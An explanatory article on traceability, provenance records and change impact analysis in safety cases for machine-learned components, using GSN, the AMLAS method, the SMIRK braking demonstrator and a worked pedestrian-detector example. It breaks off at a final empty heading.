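# Traceability and change impact analysis in assurance arguments for machine-learned components

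## Assurance arguments and components that are trained

An assurance argument is a structured set of claims, reasons and evidence that a system has a required property, usually safety. Engineers write one before the system goes into service, and assessors and regulators read it when deciding whether to approve the system for use. Traceability means that the engineers have recorded how each claim connects to the requirements, data, tests and decisions behind it. Change impact analysis means following those connections after something changes, to find out which claims and evidence the change may affect. Both practices are older than the current use of machine learning. A learned component is a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a programmer. Such components make both practices harder because developers retrain them repeatedly and cannot easily tell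 what each round of training has altered.

When the property is safety, the argument and its evidence make up a safety case. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, name nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control among the industries whose standards or regulations require one. The top claim of a safety case covers only a particular use in a particular environment, so an argument that works for a car on dry motorways may not work for the same car in snow.

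### The parts of an argument

Engineers can write an assurance argument in ordinary prose, but in a long document it is hard to see which claims depend on which others. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) shows these dependencies in a diagram. GSN began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British community of safety engineers, now defines it.

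In GSN, a claim appears in a rectangle called a "goal". It is a single statement that could be true or false, such as that a braking system can tolerate the failure of any single part. A circle called a "solution" contains only a reference to evidence, such as a test report or an audit. Because the reference is not itself a claim, the goal above it has to state what the author thinks the evidence establishes. Between a claim and the smaller claims beneath it, the author can place a parallelogram called a "strategy", which describes the reasoning step. A common strategy is to argue that the system is safe because the engineers have dealt with each identified hazard. A rounded box contains context, which fixes the scope or terms of a claim, such as which hazards or roads it covers. An oval marked A contains an assumption, which the author deliberately leaves unproved, and an oval marked J contains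 a justification, which is the author's reason for choosing a claim or reasoning step.

Two relations connect these elements. "Supported by", a line with a solid arrowhead, runs from a claim to the evidence, strategy or smaller claims that support it, and from a strategy to the claims it introduces. "In context of", a line with a hollow arrowhead, runs from a claim or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications.

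A few of the rules matter a good deal once something changes. The diagram may not contain loops, so no claim can support itself, even indirectly. An element may have several parents, so one test report can support several claims. When two or more smaller claims support a larger one, the author asserts that together they are enough, and SCSC treats the lines linking them to the larger claim as one indivisible inference. A context or assumption applies to the whole argument beneath the element it is attached to, whereas a justification applies only to its own element. If "daylight" is the context of the top claim, it limits every claim below without being written there again, which keeps the diagram readable but makes the limit easy to forget.

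An argument drawn in GSN is not necessarily valid. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) takes a two-part test of validity from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. Evidence must support every claim, and the evidence must itself be valid, resting on objective data. A GSN diagram helps mostly with the first part. An assessor can see from the diagram that a claim has a test report under it, but has to open the report to learn whether the test was sound or which version of the system the testers ran.

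### Training and retraining

Suppose a team wants a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. It first gathers images and pays people to draw a box around each pedestrian; these boxes are the labels. It then chooses an architecture, meaning the number, type and arrangement of the network's layers. The network contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which start out random or come from an earlier network. The team also chooses settings for the training run, such as how much to change the weights at each step and when to stop. A training program then feeds images through the network, measures the error between the output and the labels (the "loss"), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the team has a file of weights, which together with the architecture makes up the model.

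Paterson and colleagues put the same thing in symbols. The training set consists of *n* pairs (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), where *x*ᵢ is an image and *y*ᵢ its label, and each label is assumed to come from an unknown function *y* = *f*(*x*). Training looks for a function *h* that approximates *f*. The team wants *h* to work on images outside the training set, but any collection of images is a tiny sample of what a camera might record, because one frame of high-definition colour video consists of more than six million numbers.

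Trained networks complicate assurance arguments because no line of code defines a concept such as a pedestrian. In conventional software, an engineer can often point to the function that implements a requirement, but in a trained network any effect of the requirement is spread across the choice of data and millions of weights. Training also involves random steps, so a team usually trains many candidate models, each different from the others, and picks one.

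Teams retrain models for several reasons. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, mention data collected in service, which may allow a better model, and drift, where the inputs in operation move away from the data used in development. They add that the original assumptions about the environment may prove wrong or stop being true. A team may also retrain to fix a fault. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, give the example of a model that fails more often in bright sunlight. The team has no faulty line of code to correct, so it may have to collect more sunlit images. Other reasons are commercial. For example, a manufacturer that sold a function for daytime use may want to offer it at night, which widens the operating domain (the conditions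 in which the system is meant to work). A model can also change when its supplier decides to update it. According to Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, this can alter an application built on another company's language model, sometimes without notice.

Retraining produces a new model, but the existing safety case was written for the old one. Picardi and colleagues point out that engineers may be unable to predict how even a small change in the data will affect the model's behaviour. They say current practice would therefore require a full new assessment after every retraining, which they consider disproportionate to many of the changes.

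### The six stages of AMLAS

The guidance by Hawkins and colleagues sets out a procedure for a full assessment of this kind. Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a University of York method for building a learned component's safety case alongside the component. It is intended mainly for supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) before deployment. Each of its six stages produces artefacts (any items that come out of development, from requirements to model files) and a piece of GSN argument that refers to them.

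| Stage | What the team does | Main artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety assurance scoping | Works out which of the system's safety requirements fall to the component | Safety requirements allocated to the component |
| 2. Safety requirements assurance | Turns them into requirements that the team can measure on a model | Machine-learning safety requirements; results of validating them |
| 3. Data management | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Data requirements and their justification; development, internal test and verification data; data generation log; validation results |
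| 4. Model learning | Trains candidate models and selects one | Model; development log; internal test results |
| 5. Model verification | Tests the chosen model, independently of its developers, on data they have not seen | Verification results; verification log |
| 6. Model deployment | Installs the model in the real system and tests it there | Record of assumptions about the system and its surroundings; integration test results |

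The order is not strict. Poor results in stage 5 can send the team back to collect data, or even to reconsider the requirements.

In the stop-sign detector that Paterson and colleagues use as a worked example, each stage builds on the ones before. Stage 1 requires the detector to find and correctly locate a stop sign in 95% of the video frames where one is within 80 metres. That distance depends on assumptions about the car's speed and how well it brakes on a bad road. Stage 2 replaces this requirement with one that a tester can compute, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit. The model must reach it across listed levels of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign. The images used in stage 3 come from Germany, so the team must remove signs that do not apply on British roads.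 It also adds synthetic images because too few show heavy rain. Stage 4 produces several models that meet the requirements, and the team picks the best compromise between missed signs and false alarms. For stage 5, it assembles deliberately hard cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and poor light. In stage 6, the vehicle's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the weights less precisely, which may make the model worse, and the team reruns its verification tests on that computer.

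Some steps in this chain depend on judgement. The figure of 0.90 is acceptable only if it ensures the 95% at 80 metres, and the researchers say that how to define such measures precisely is still an open question. They also specify that the deployment stage applies to every later update of the component as well as to its first installation.

### An example: a pedestrian detector

Pedestrian detection is a common test case in this field. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) derives requirements for a self-driving car on British roads in daylight. The detector must identify people on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away, miss a person in no more than one frame in five, and place each person within 50 centimetres of their true position.

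The following example has a similar setting but is much simpler, and its product and figures are invented. In a car's emergency braking system, a camera sends images to a trained network, the detector, which reports any pedestrians, and a controller decides whether to brake. The top claim of the assurance argument is that the detector meets its safety requirements. The claim's context is the operating domain, which is urban roads in daylight. Five claims support the top claim, each with one item of evidence.

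| Name | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DATA | The data cover the operating domain | Coverage report |
| LABEL | The labelling process was under control | Process audit |
| MISS | The detector misses at most 2% of pedestrians, at 95% confidence | Test results |
| ROBUST | Detection survives small disturbances of the image | Robustness results |
| TIME | The detector delivers its answers in time | Timing test on the target hardware |

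In GSN this is a small diagram with one rectangle at the top, a context box beside it, a strategy below, and then five rectangles with a circle under each. The DATA and LABEL claims are about the images and the people who marked them. They correspond to stage 3 of AMLAS and would make sense before any network existed. MISS and ROBUST are about the behaviour of one trained model and correspond to stage 5. TIME corresponds to stage 6, because a model has no speed until it runs on a computer. Hawkins and colleagues also note that nobody can fully test a real-time requirement on the model alone.

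Testers cannot observe the detector's true miss rate, only the misses in a sample. In MISS, "at 95% confidence" means that a detector whose true miss rate exceeded 2% would have at most a one-in-twenty chance of passing the test. If the detector misses nobody, a sample of 149 independently chosen pedestrians is just large enough, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is slightly below 0.05. Each miss increases the sample size required. The context applies to everything beneath the top claim, so the sample must come from urban roads in daylight for the result to support MISS.

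Real safety cases are far larger. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) needed 34 artefacts for a pedestrian braking demonstrator that runs only in a simulator. Nobody can keep all the dependencies in their head at that size, and Kelly and McDermid warn in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* that a single change may make many others necessary. They also give rules for following a change through a GSN diagram. They expect almost every safety case to need updating even if nobody touches the system, because engineers usually write it from predictions, before the system has operated.

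Two questions then recur: what does a property depend on, and what does a change affect? An assessor asks the first to find out why anyone should believe MISS, and which test, model and images it depends on. The second comes from an engineer who has just retrained the detector on more pictures of people in low sun and wonders which of the five claims still hold.

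## Trace links, and what they can connect in a trained network

A trace link is a recorded relation between two artefacts, or between an artefact and an element of the assurance argument. Engineers have to rely on these records to work out which claims still hold after retraining. A complete record identifies both items, their versions and the kind of relation, as in "Version 3 of the test report verifies version 2 of the miss-rate requirement". The reference in a GSN solution is also a trace link, because it connects a claim to a piece of evidence.

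A dependency exists whether or not anyone has recorded it as a link. For example, a test result depends on the model because another model could give another result. A link is missing when a dependency has not been recorded, and invalid when the recorded dependency does not exist. Real projects have both problems. *TVR* (2025), a study of automated link checking, describes a car project whose engineers had recorded 2,132 links between 1,320 stakeholder requirements and 48 system requirements. Manual mistakes and changes between versions had left a considerable number of links invalid or missing. *Semantically Enhanced Software Traceability* (2018) reports that links are often incomplete and inaccurate even in safety-critical systems.

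A provenance record identifies the data, code, settings and software that produced a given model or result. Because it records events, a program can write it during training, whereas linking a requirement to a piece of code usually takes human judgement. A provenance record for the pedestrian detector might show that training program 2.4 produced model 7 from image set 12, but not whether image set 12 was suitable.

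That requires a justification, which is a reason for thinking that one item satisfies or supports another. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes a trace as a pragmatic substitute for the argument that engineers would like to give. A link contains no reason, but people who have to write a link will at least wonder whether there is a reason for it.

A trace link can record that one requirement refines a broader one, that code implements a requirement, that a test verifies it, that a model derives from its training data, or that evidence supports a claim. Engineers need to know the kind of link because a change at one end does not always matter at the other. If a miss-rate requirement changes, the old test may no longer be appropriate, but correcting a table in the test report does not change the requirement. Links between smaller items let the team identify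 more precisely what a change affects, but there are more of them to maintain.

### Two-way links in ordinary software

In ordinary software, a trace link can be as simple as a comment containing only a requirement's identifier. Aravantinos and Diehl give the example of a comment such as REQ_123 above a function. Engineers usually look up the code and the requirement and add the comment by hand.

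DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, requires a chain of links. High-level requirements state what the software must do. Engineers refine these into low-level requirements, from which a programmer can write the code "without further information". Engineers can write a detailed requirement for a function only after deciding which functions the software will have, so the standard also requires a software architecture, which defines the components and the connections between them. The engineers then link each level to the next in both directions.

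Suppose the controller in the emergency braking system must brake when a pedestrian is in the car's path, sound a warning, and release the brakes once the path is clear. A reviewer who starts from these three requirements finds functions for braking and warning but none for releasing the brakes, which the programmers forgot. When the reviewer starts from the code, they find a third function that matches no requirement. It turns off the braking when a technician connects a laptop, and somebody left it in after a workshop test. Tests of the other functions might not reveal either fault.

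Some low-level requirements legitimately have no parent among the high-level requirements because they come from design decisions. DO-178C does not require engineers to trace the architecture back to the high-level requirements. The standard also does not fix the order of work, so a team may write code before requirements. It could even add all the links at the end, although Aravantinos and Diehl advise against that.

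A script can check that every function has a link to a requirement, but a reviewer has to read both to find out whether the function does what the requirement says.

### Why the chain breaks

A programmer could write a requirement number above the code of the pedestrian detector too. The comment would be correct but nearly useless, because the same code with different weights might detect traffic cones. Nobody can write a low-level requirement from which a programmer could set the weights. Even the small network in SMIRK, the simulated braking system of Borg and colleagues, has about 7.5 million parameters.

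Aravantinos and Diehl attribute the difficulty more to the task than to the network. If engineers could break "find pedestrians" down into requirements detailed enough to program from, they would not need a network. Networks came to dominate computer vision because they outperformed decades of attempts at such a breakdown.

Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, a review of verification methods, also note that source code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing, which the car safety standard ISO 26262 prescribes, do not apply to trained networks. In a typical detector, every image passes through the same lines of code, so a single test image can execute nearly all of them and reveal almost nothing about the weights.

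### What could replace the low-level requirements

Aravantinos and Diehl look for artefacts that play the same role. A programmer needs the low-level requirements and the architecture to write code. A training program needs the training data, the network architecture and what they call the learning configuration. This last item covers everything else that influences training, including the loss function, the learning rate, the maximum number of steps, the random seeds and the versions of the software and hardware. Their mapping looks like this:

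| Ordinary software | Trained network |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements | The same |
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training data, network architecture and learning configuration |
| Source code | Hand-written code for the network, plus the weights that training generates |
| Tests against high-level requirements | Validation and test data, on which nobody expects a perfect score |
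| Tests against low-level requirements | None |

Some of the new links are easy to make, such as the link from a file of weights to the version of the dataset that produced it. The team should record this link, because people easily lose track of which version was used. Linking the data to the requirements is harder. If the detector must recognise obstacles in an urban context, then every image in the dataset will be urban, and the team could link all of them to that one requirement, but the links would give no reason for including any particular image.

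Their solution is the domain coverage model, a new artefact between the requirement and the data. It divides the domain into parts, such as one-way streets and roundabouts. The team links each image to its part and each part to the requirement. The same method can apply to labels. If the network has to report where a pedestrian is, the labelled positions should cover the possible positions.

With the domain divided into parts, the links can again be checked in both directions. A part without images corresponds to an unimplemented requirement. If an image fits no part, like code that no requirement calls for, either it does not belong in the dataset or the model of the domain is incomplete. Defining the parts can also reveal disagreement about the requirement itself, such as whether a stretch of motorway inside the city limits counts as urban.

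The parts should be small enough to reveal gaps in the data, but not so small that the team can't fill them. Suppose that the detector team has 20,000 training images. Four types of road, three kinds of daylight and three ranges of distance give 36 parts, with an average of 556 images in each. If the part for distant pedestrians at roundabouts in low sun is empty, the team has found a gap that the word "urban" concealed. If it then adds ten kinds of clothing and ten degrees of visibility, it has 3,600 parts with fewer than six images each on average, and it will probably never fill them all. Aravantinos and Diehl give the same advice in general terms: a part with too many images is too broad, and one with too few is too narrow. They do not define "too many" or "too few", and they accept that a team may only find the right level of detail after it has collected some data.

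This leaves the architecture, the learning configuration and the weights. Engineers mostly arrive at these by trial and error, so often the only reason they can give for a version is that it did better than the one before. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore propose to trace the engineers' decisions. The team first defines a metric that suits the function, for example one that penalises mistaking a pedestrian for a car but not mistaking a car for a pedestrian. The team then links every value of the metric to the weights and architecture that achieved it, and every new version to its predecessor and the predecessor's value. A reviewer can then check that each step in the chain was an improvement. If the team changes the metric halfway through the project, it has to recheck the whole chain.

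### Limits of the proposal

Aravantinos and Diehl call the process a big hindrance for practitioners and acknowledge several gaps. The most serious one here is that they assume a fixed dataset, since retraining usually begins with a change to the data. They acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic for self-driving cars, whose developers keep collecting data, and they leave open how a team should trace new images as they arrive or argue that an image adds something.

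A developer can also hide trials, for example by delivering the fiftieth attempt and claiming that it was the first. Aravantinos and Diehl consider requiring every chain to start from a catalogue of simple networks, but the developer could then link the final version directly to a simple one. Limiting each step, for instance to one added layer, would prevent this, but it would also rule out networks that perform well only after several layers are added. When several companies build a system together, a full and honest history of trials may also reveal trade secrets.

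SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, rejected the paper in 2019, and the revised version includes the anonymous reviews. One reviewer thought that developers could apply the idea immediately. Another praised the links between versions and metric values but objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its high-level requirements. A third complained that the paper covers each idea in about half a page and evaluates no concrete metric.

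The objection about confidence is correct. In ordinary software, a reviewer can read a function and check whether it meets its low-level requirement, but nobody can determine a network's behaviour from its training images. The detector may miss people in low sun even if the dataset contains hundreds of examples. In the argument for the pedestrian detector, the coverage model therefore supports the DATA claim but not MISS. The coverage model becomes more useful if the team also links test images to its parts, because the team can then calculate separate miss rates for distant pedestrians or for low sun.

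### How deep to trace

Borg (2019), in *Explainability First!*, asks how far into a network engineers should trace a critical requirement. They could stop at the source code that calls a machine-learning library, or go on to the model, its architecture, its weights or even particular training examples. Borg suspects they may need to trace to several of these, since safety evidence is usually meant to be exhaustive.

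How deep into the network a trace link should go depends on the question. A link to the library call helps when the library changes, but it is the same for every model. A link to the model file is indispensable because it identifies what the testers ran. The architecture matters for requirements such as TIME. SMIRK's developers chose a small version of the public YOLOv5 detector because it offered the best balance between speed and accuracy, so a link from this speed requirement to that choice is easy to understand. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that a training program could in theory link each weight to the images that influenced it most, but they reject the idea because a reviewer who cannot interpret the weight learns nothing from the link.

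For training examples there are two separate questions: did the team use this image, and did the image matter? The team can record the answer to the first. Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, built a system called FG-Trac that logs for each sample whether the team used it for training, validation or testing, and at which stages. The answer to the second question can only be an estimate. FG-Trac includes one, based on an existing method called TracInCP, which uses copies of the model saved at several points during training:

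*I*(*s*ⱼ → *s*ᵢ) = Σ_c ∇ℓ(θ_c, *s*ᵢ) · ∇ℓ(θ_c, *s*ⱼ)

Here *s*ⱼ is a training image, *s*ᵢ is the image whose result the engineer wants to explain, θ_c is the weights in saved copy *c*, and ℓ is the loss. The gradient ∇ℓ is a list with one number per weight, showing how the loss on an image would change if that weight increased slightly. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. A positive result means a small training step on *s*ⱼ would also reduce the loss on *s*ᵢ.

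In a toy network with two weights and two saved copies, suppose the gradients in the earlier copy are (2, 1) and (1, 3). Their dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. In the later copy the gradients are (1, 0) and (−2, 1), which gives −2. The total is 3, so the training image helped on balance.

### What training-data attribution can add

Methods of this kind go by the name of training-data attribution. The underlying question, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) formulates it, is how a prediction would change if somebody altered or removed a particular training example. To answer it directly for 20,000 images, the team would have to train 20,000 more models. Influence functions are a cheaper approximation:

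*I*(*z*, *z*′) = ∇ℓ(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*)

The formula again compares the gradients of a training example *z* and a query *z*′. The matrix *H* contains the second derivatives of the training loss and corrects for the loss's curvature around the final weights. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, which is usually not the case for neural networks.

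In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used small language models to test whether the methods still find the right examples. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and removed the sentences containing it from the training text. They then trained one model on the full text and another on the reduced text. For the cases that only the first model got right, they checked how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores came from the removed set.

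The share varied widely, reaching 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars" but only 30% for reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself"), where a simple keyword search scored 100%. For facts it was at most 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two names involved, such as Paris without France. Removing the supporting sentences had lowered that model's accuracy on the facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model had evidently learned many of its answers in some other way, so there may be no definite set of examples that an engineer could link them to. These were text models, each trained once, and image detectors may behave differently.

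Even with better approximations, influence scores would still depend on how influence is defined. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a simple classifier of clothing pictures for which they could calculate influence accurately. Removing an example gave a different ranking from increasing its weight. The ranking also changed when they measured the classifier's raw output score instead of its loss, and the ranking after a single training step had almost nothing in common with the one after full re-optimisation. A team that stores an attribution score should therefore also record how the example was changed, what was measured and how much training followed the change.

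The score also applies to only one trained model. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, stress that training on the same dataset can yield different models, and propose predicting how the data affect the range of training outcomes. Until such methods are practical for large detectors, a team should expect to recompute its scores after each retraining.

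Attribution is still useful for suggesting what to investigate. If the detector misses a pedestrian in a dark coat, an engineer can check the fifty most influential training images for wrong labels. Li and colleagues found that the choice of what to measure strongly affects how well this search works. A person can confirm a wrong label by looking at the image, and the correction then supports the LABEL claim. The attribution score alone is poor evidence for any of the five claims.

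### A chain in the SMIRK safety case

Readers can follow recorded links from a hazard to a test result in the open safety case for SMIRK. The chain below concerns pedestrians who are only partly visible to the camera.

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | SMIRK misses a pedestrian and does not brake |
| System safety requirement | Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
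| Requirement on the learned component | Identify pedestrians whenever the radar data indicate a collision within four seconds |
| Data requirement | Include partial views of people crossing the road |
| Data generation log | Eight simulated people, each in 616 scenarios with varying speeds, directions and positions |
| Test | Separate results for partly visible pedestrians |
| Result on the verification data | 866 of 1,031 found by the detector, and 805 left after a second network rejects unusual images |

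A matrix links the 12 requirements on the component, in rows, to the 19 data requirements, in columns. A cross means that the data requirement helps to meet the component requirement, at least in part. This makes it quick to find out why the dataset contains partial views, or which component requirements would be harder to meet without them.

The separate test is valuable because it reveals a weakness that is not apparent from the overall miss rate. SMIRK is allowed to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and the complete component passes with 3.2%. It misses 22% of partly visible pedestrians, but they appear in only about one in 200 verification images. Borg and colleagues record this weakness in SMIRK's log of erroneous behaviour, where the designers of other vehicle systems can take it into account.

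SMIRK's testers count a pedestrian as partly visible when the box around the person touches the edge of the picture. The operating domain contains one pedestrian and no other traffic, so nobody steps out from behind a parked van. Someone who follows the chain without reading the definitions could easily take the result as evidence about pedestrians partly hidden by parked vans.

Some links in the preprint are wrong or missing. The test for partly visible pedestrians is linked to the data requirement about viewing angles, although another requirement covers partial views. An engineer who changed the partial views and followed the recorded links would miss the test that matters most. The requirement that the data include both positive and negative examples has no column in the matrix. The matrix also lists one requirement, on misses in consecutive frames, as unrelated to the data requirements,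 although these misses depend on the training images as other misses do.

A more serious problem with that same requirement is that its test is too lenient. The requirement is that in 99% of sequences of five frames, SMIRK shall not miss a pedestrian in more than one frame. At most 1% of sequences may therefore contain two or more misses, but the test allows 3%. On the verification data the complete component has 2.3%, and the authors report the requirement as satisfied. The detector alone, at 0.13%, would have met the 1% limit. A program that looked only for missing links would not detect the problem, because the link from requirement to test exists.

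SMIRK is a research demonstrator, and enough of it is public for outsiders to notice such mistakes. Its partners also formally inspected the requirements and the data specification. Commercial safety cases are larger and usually confidential, so similar mistakes are probably common and harder to find.

### What a provenance record must hold

A chain of requirements and tests is of little use if nobody knows which model the testers ran or how the team made it. To train the model again, another engineer would need at least the following:

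| Part of the process | What to record |
|---|---|
| Collection | The exact version of the data, its sources and dates, the sensor calibration and driver versions |
| Labelling | The instructions, the people or programs that labelled, and how they settled disagreements |
| Preparation | Filters, removal of duplicates, other processing, and the split into training and test data |
| Starting point | The architecture and the initial weights, including any pretrained model and its version |
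| Training | The training code, loss function, learning rate, stopping rule and random seeds |
| Environment | Hardware and the versions of all software |
| Selection and installation | The criterion for choosing a model, decision thresholds and any compression |

Small omissions from the trace record can matter. SMIRK's developers trained the network without pretrained weights, for ten passes through the data in batches of eight images. They then set the system to report a pedestrian only if the network's confidence is at least 0.448. A different threshold would change the detector's misses and false alarms, even with the same weights. Storing the data can also be difficult. The SMIRK dataset takes up 185 gigabytes, far too much for the site that hosts the code, so the team had to negotiate with a national AI organisation to store it.

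A team can easily miss changes made to data before it receives them. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, give the example of a data vendor that changes its cleaning procedure without notice. A new rule for routing data inside the company can also alter the mix of training examples while the sources and the training code stay the same. The software environment is also large, since the 48 open-source projects in their example AI system depend on 11,508 packages. Standard formats do not yet cover everything. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) lists the fields for data and models in SPDX 3.0, an open format for inventories of software components. These include preprocessing, training settings and known limitations, but the configuration of the environment is only proposed for version 3.1.

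Retraining from a complete record may not reproduce the same weights. Aravantinos and Diehl want the data, architecture and learning configuration to determine the network uniquely, but Cesarano and Monperrus write that in practice nobody can reproduce trained models bit for bit. The team should therefore keep the weights as well as the training record, along with a hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. An assessor can use the hash to confirm that the model in the car is the one that was tested. With ordinary software, the assessor may also be able to rebuild the program from source and compare hashes. This check does not work for a trained model, so the hash cannot show that the model came from the recorded training run.

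FG-Trac, by Chen and colleagues, protects the log itself by combining the hashes of all its entries into a single hash and publishing that hash on a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter. If a developer edits an entry after publication, the hashes no longer match. However, the method does not guarantee that the entries were true or complete when the hash was published. For example, a developer could leave out forty-nine failed trials and publish a consistent log of only the fiftieth.

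### Links that stop at a supplier

Many teams start from a network that another company has trained. They may replace its last layers or continue training it on their own images. Aravantinos and Diehl concede that their links do not cover the original training, because it served a different task. The team can link its model to the supplier's file, but any links from that file to its data and trials exist only at the supplier. An open-source network may be no easier to trace. The 2019 review by Borg and colleagues cites a report prepared for NASA, which states that scattered communities often develop AI algorithms together, making documentation and traceability hard to reconstruct.

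Cesarano and Monperrus describe a case in which, without forward links, nobody could list all the systems derived from Stable Diffusion after researchers found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train that image generator. Cesarano and Monperrus also describe dependencies that no software tool records. For example, an adapter is a small set of additional weights for one particular base model, and no package manager checks that the two are still compatible after an update.

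When a supplier runs the model on its own computers, the team may have no file to link to, and the name "GPT-4" in a test report does not identify the version tested. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Customers could not select the earlier version, and OpenAI had published no list of changes.

If the supplier of the pedestrian detector's base network keeps its data secret, the team can still test the finished detector for MISS, ROBUST and TIME. Its evidence for DATA and LABEL covers only the images it added itself. For the rest, it has to obtain evidence from the supplier, narrow the two claims, or state an assumption in the argument where an assessor will see it. If the team took its test images from a public collection, it also cannot rule out that the supplier trained on the same images, which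 could make the measured miss rate too low and weaken MISS.

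## Change impact analysis: which claims and evidence a change may affect

An engineer who has changed the detector, or wants to sell it for a new use, can follow the trace links from the change to the claims that may depend on it. Kelly and McDermid describe how to do this in a GSN diagram, and later researchers turned similar rules into algorithms. They all aim to revise the safety case without rewriting it from scratch.

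### From a change to a repaired argument

Kelly and McDermid drew on the literature and on discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce. They concluded that engineers often fail to see that a minor-looking change matters. Their process has five steps:

1. Recognise that something may have undermined the safety case.
2. Find the element of the argument that the change affects directly (the challenged element) and put a cross on it.
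3. Follow the links from that element to see what else the change may affect.
4. Choose a recovery, such as a new test or a different design.
5. Repair the argument from the top down.

They call steps 1 to 3 the damage phase and steps 4 and 5 the recovery phase.

The first step can be difficult because the system may not have changed. In some British trains, a buzzer sounds when the train passes a signal at danger. The safety case relies on the assumption that drivers respond to the buzzer, though it may not state this. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex, which makes the assumption false. Other changes come from outside the system, such as a new regulation after an accident, or an owner's wish to run a nuclear reactor for longer than its designers intended.

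In the second step, the engineer expresses the change as a challenge to a requirement, an item of evidence or a piece of context. For example, if operating data contradict the failure rates in an analysis, the engineer marks the challenge with a cross on the GSN solution that refers to the analysis. If an airline wants to fly an aircraft beyond the limits stated in a context box, the cross goes on that box.

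### How a change spreads

When a claim, strategy or item of evidence changes, all its links to other elements become doubtful. It may no longer support the claim above it, the elements below may no longer support it, and it may no longer fit its context.

Suppose the detector team tightens MISS from a 2% miss rate to 1%. This probably strengthens support for the top claim, but the existing evidence for MISS is now too weak. A test on 149 pedestrians with no misses was just enough to support 2% at 95% confidence. To support 1% at the same confidence, the testers need 299 pedestrians with no misses, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is slightly below 0.05.

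A changed context affects more elements, because everything beneath a claim inherits the claim's context. The change therefore challenges the claim and everything beneath it, and the challenge spreads from each of these elements by the ordinary rules. For example, if the manufacturer also wants to offer the detector for use at night, the cross goes on the context box "urban roads in daylight". That box belongs to the top claim, so the challenge reaches all twelve other elements of the small diagram.

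The rules identify only the potential impact. Kelly and McDermid call the approach pessimistic and leave it to a safety engineer to examine each element and find the actual impact. In the night-time example, the engineer would find that the coverage report contains no night images and that the miss-rate test did not measure performance in the dark. The timing test may well still be valid, because the network probably does about as much computation on a dark image as on a bright one.

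Kelly and McDermid also recommend recording why the engineer judged an element unaffected. A wrong judgment stops the search early, and without a record nobody can review it. Their software tool follows the links, but the engineer must direct it along each path.

### A flaw in a timing tool

Their main example is a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor. One claim is that the computer responds in less than 5 seconds. Two claims support it: an analysis of the program code puts the worst-case response at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. After the safety case is accepted, somebody discovers a flaw in the analysis tool.

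The engineer challenges the timing analysis results by marking them with a cross. The challenge spreads to the claim that the analysis found the longest path through the code, then to the figure of 2.7 seconds, and then to the 5-second claim. The engineer then notices that the test result still supports the 5-second claim, with 2.6 seconds to spare.

The engineer could accept the damage, but the remaining argument would be weaker. Tests reveal only the slowest response that the testers provoked, whereas a correct timing analysis covers every path. The engineer could also postpone the repair and combine it with others, or replace the timing analysis with a different kind of argument. Kelly and McDermid prefer to repeat the analysis with a corrected tool, because only the tool was flawed.

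Before doing so, the engineer has to check whether the recovery would damage anything. Here it would not, but the check highlights the assumption that the analysis uses the right execution time for each machine instruction. The new analysis must preserve that assumption. A change to the design would be riskier, because it could invalidate evidence elsewhere and start another round of damage and recovery.

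The engineer then repairs the argument from the top down, settling what each claim must state before looking for its support. If the new worst case is 2.9 seconds, the 5-second claim still holds. The claim below it must now give 2.9 seconds instead of 2.7, the claim about the longest path can keep its wording, and the solution must refer to the new results.

When the old claim cannot be restored, Kelly and McDermid suggest asking whether a weaker requirement, a narrower context or additional evidence would make the argument hold again. Evidence gathered for a wider context may not support a claim about a narrower one. For example, if the team restricts the detector to lit streets at night, they cannot tell from an average miss rate over all streets how often it misses people on the lit ones.

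### Margins and independent evidence

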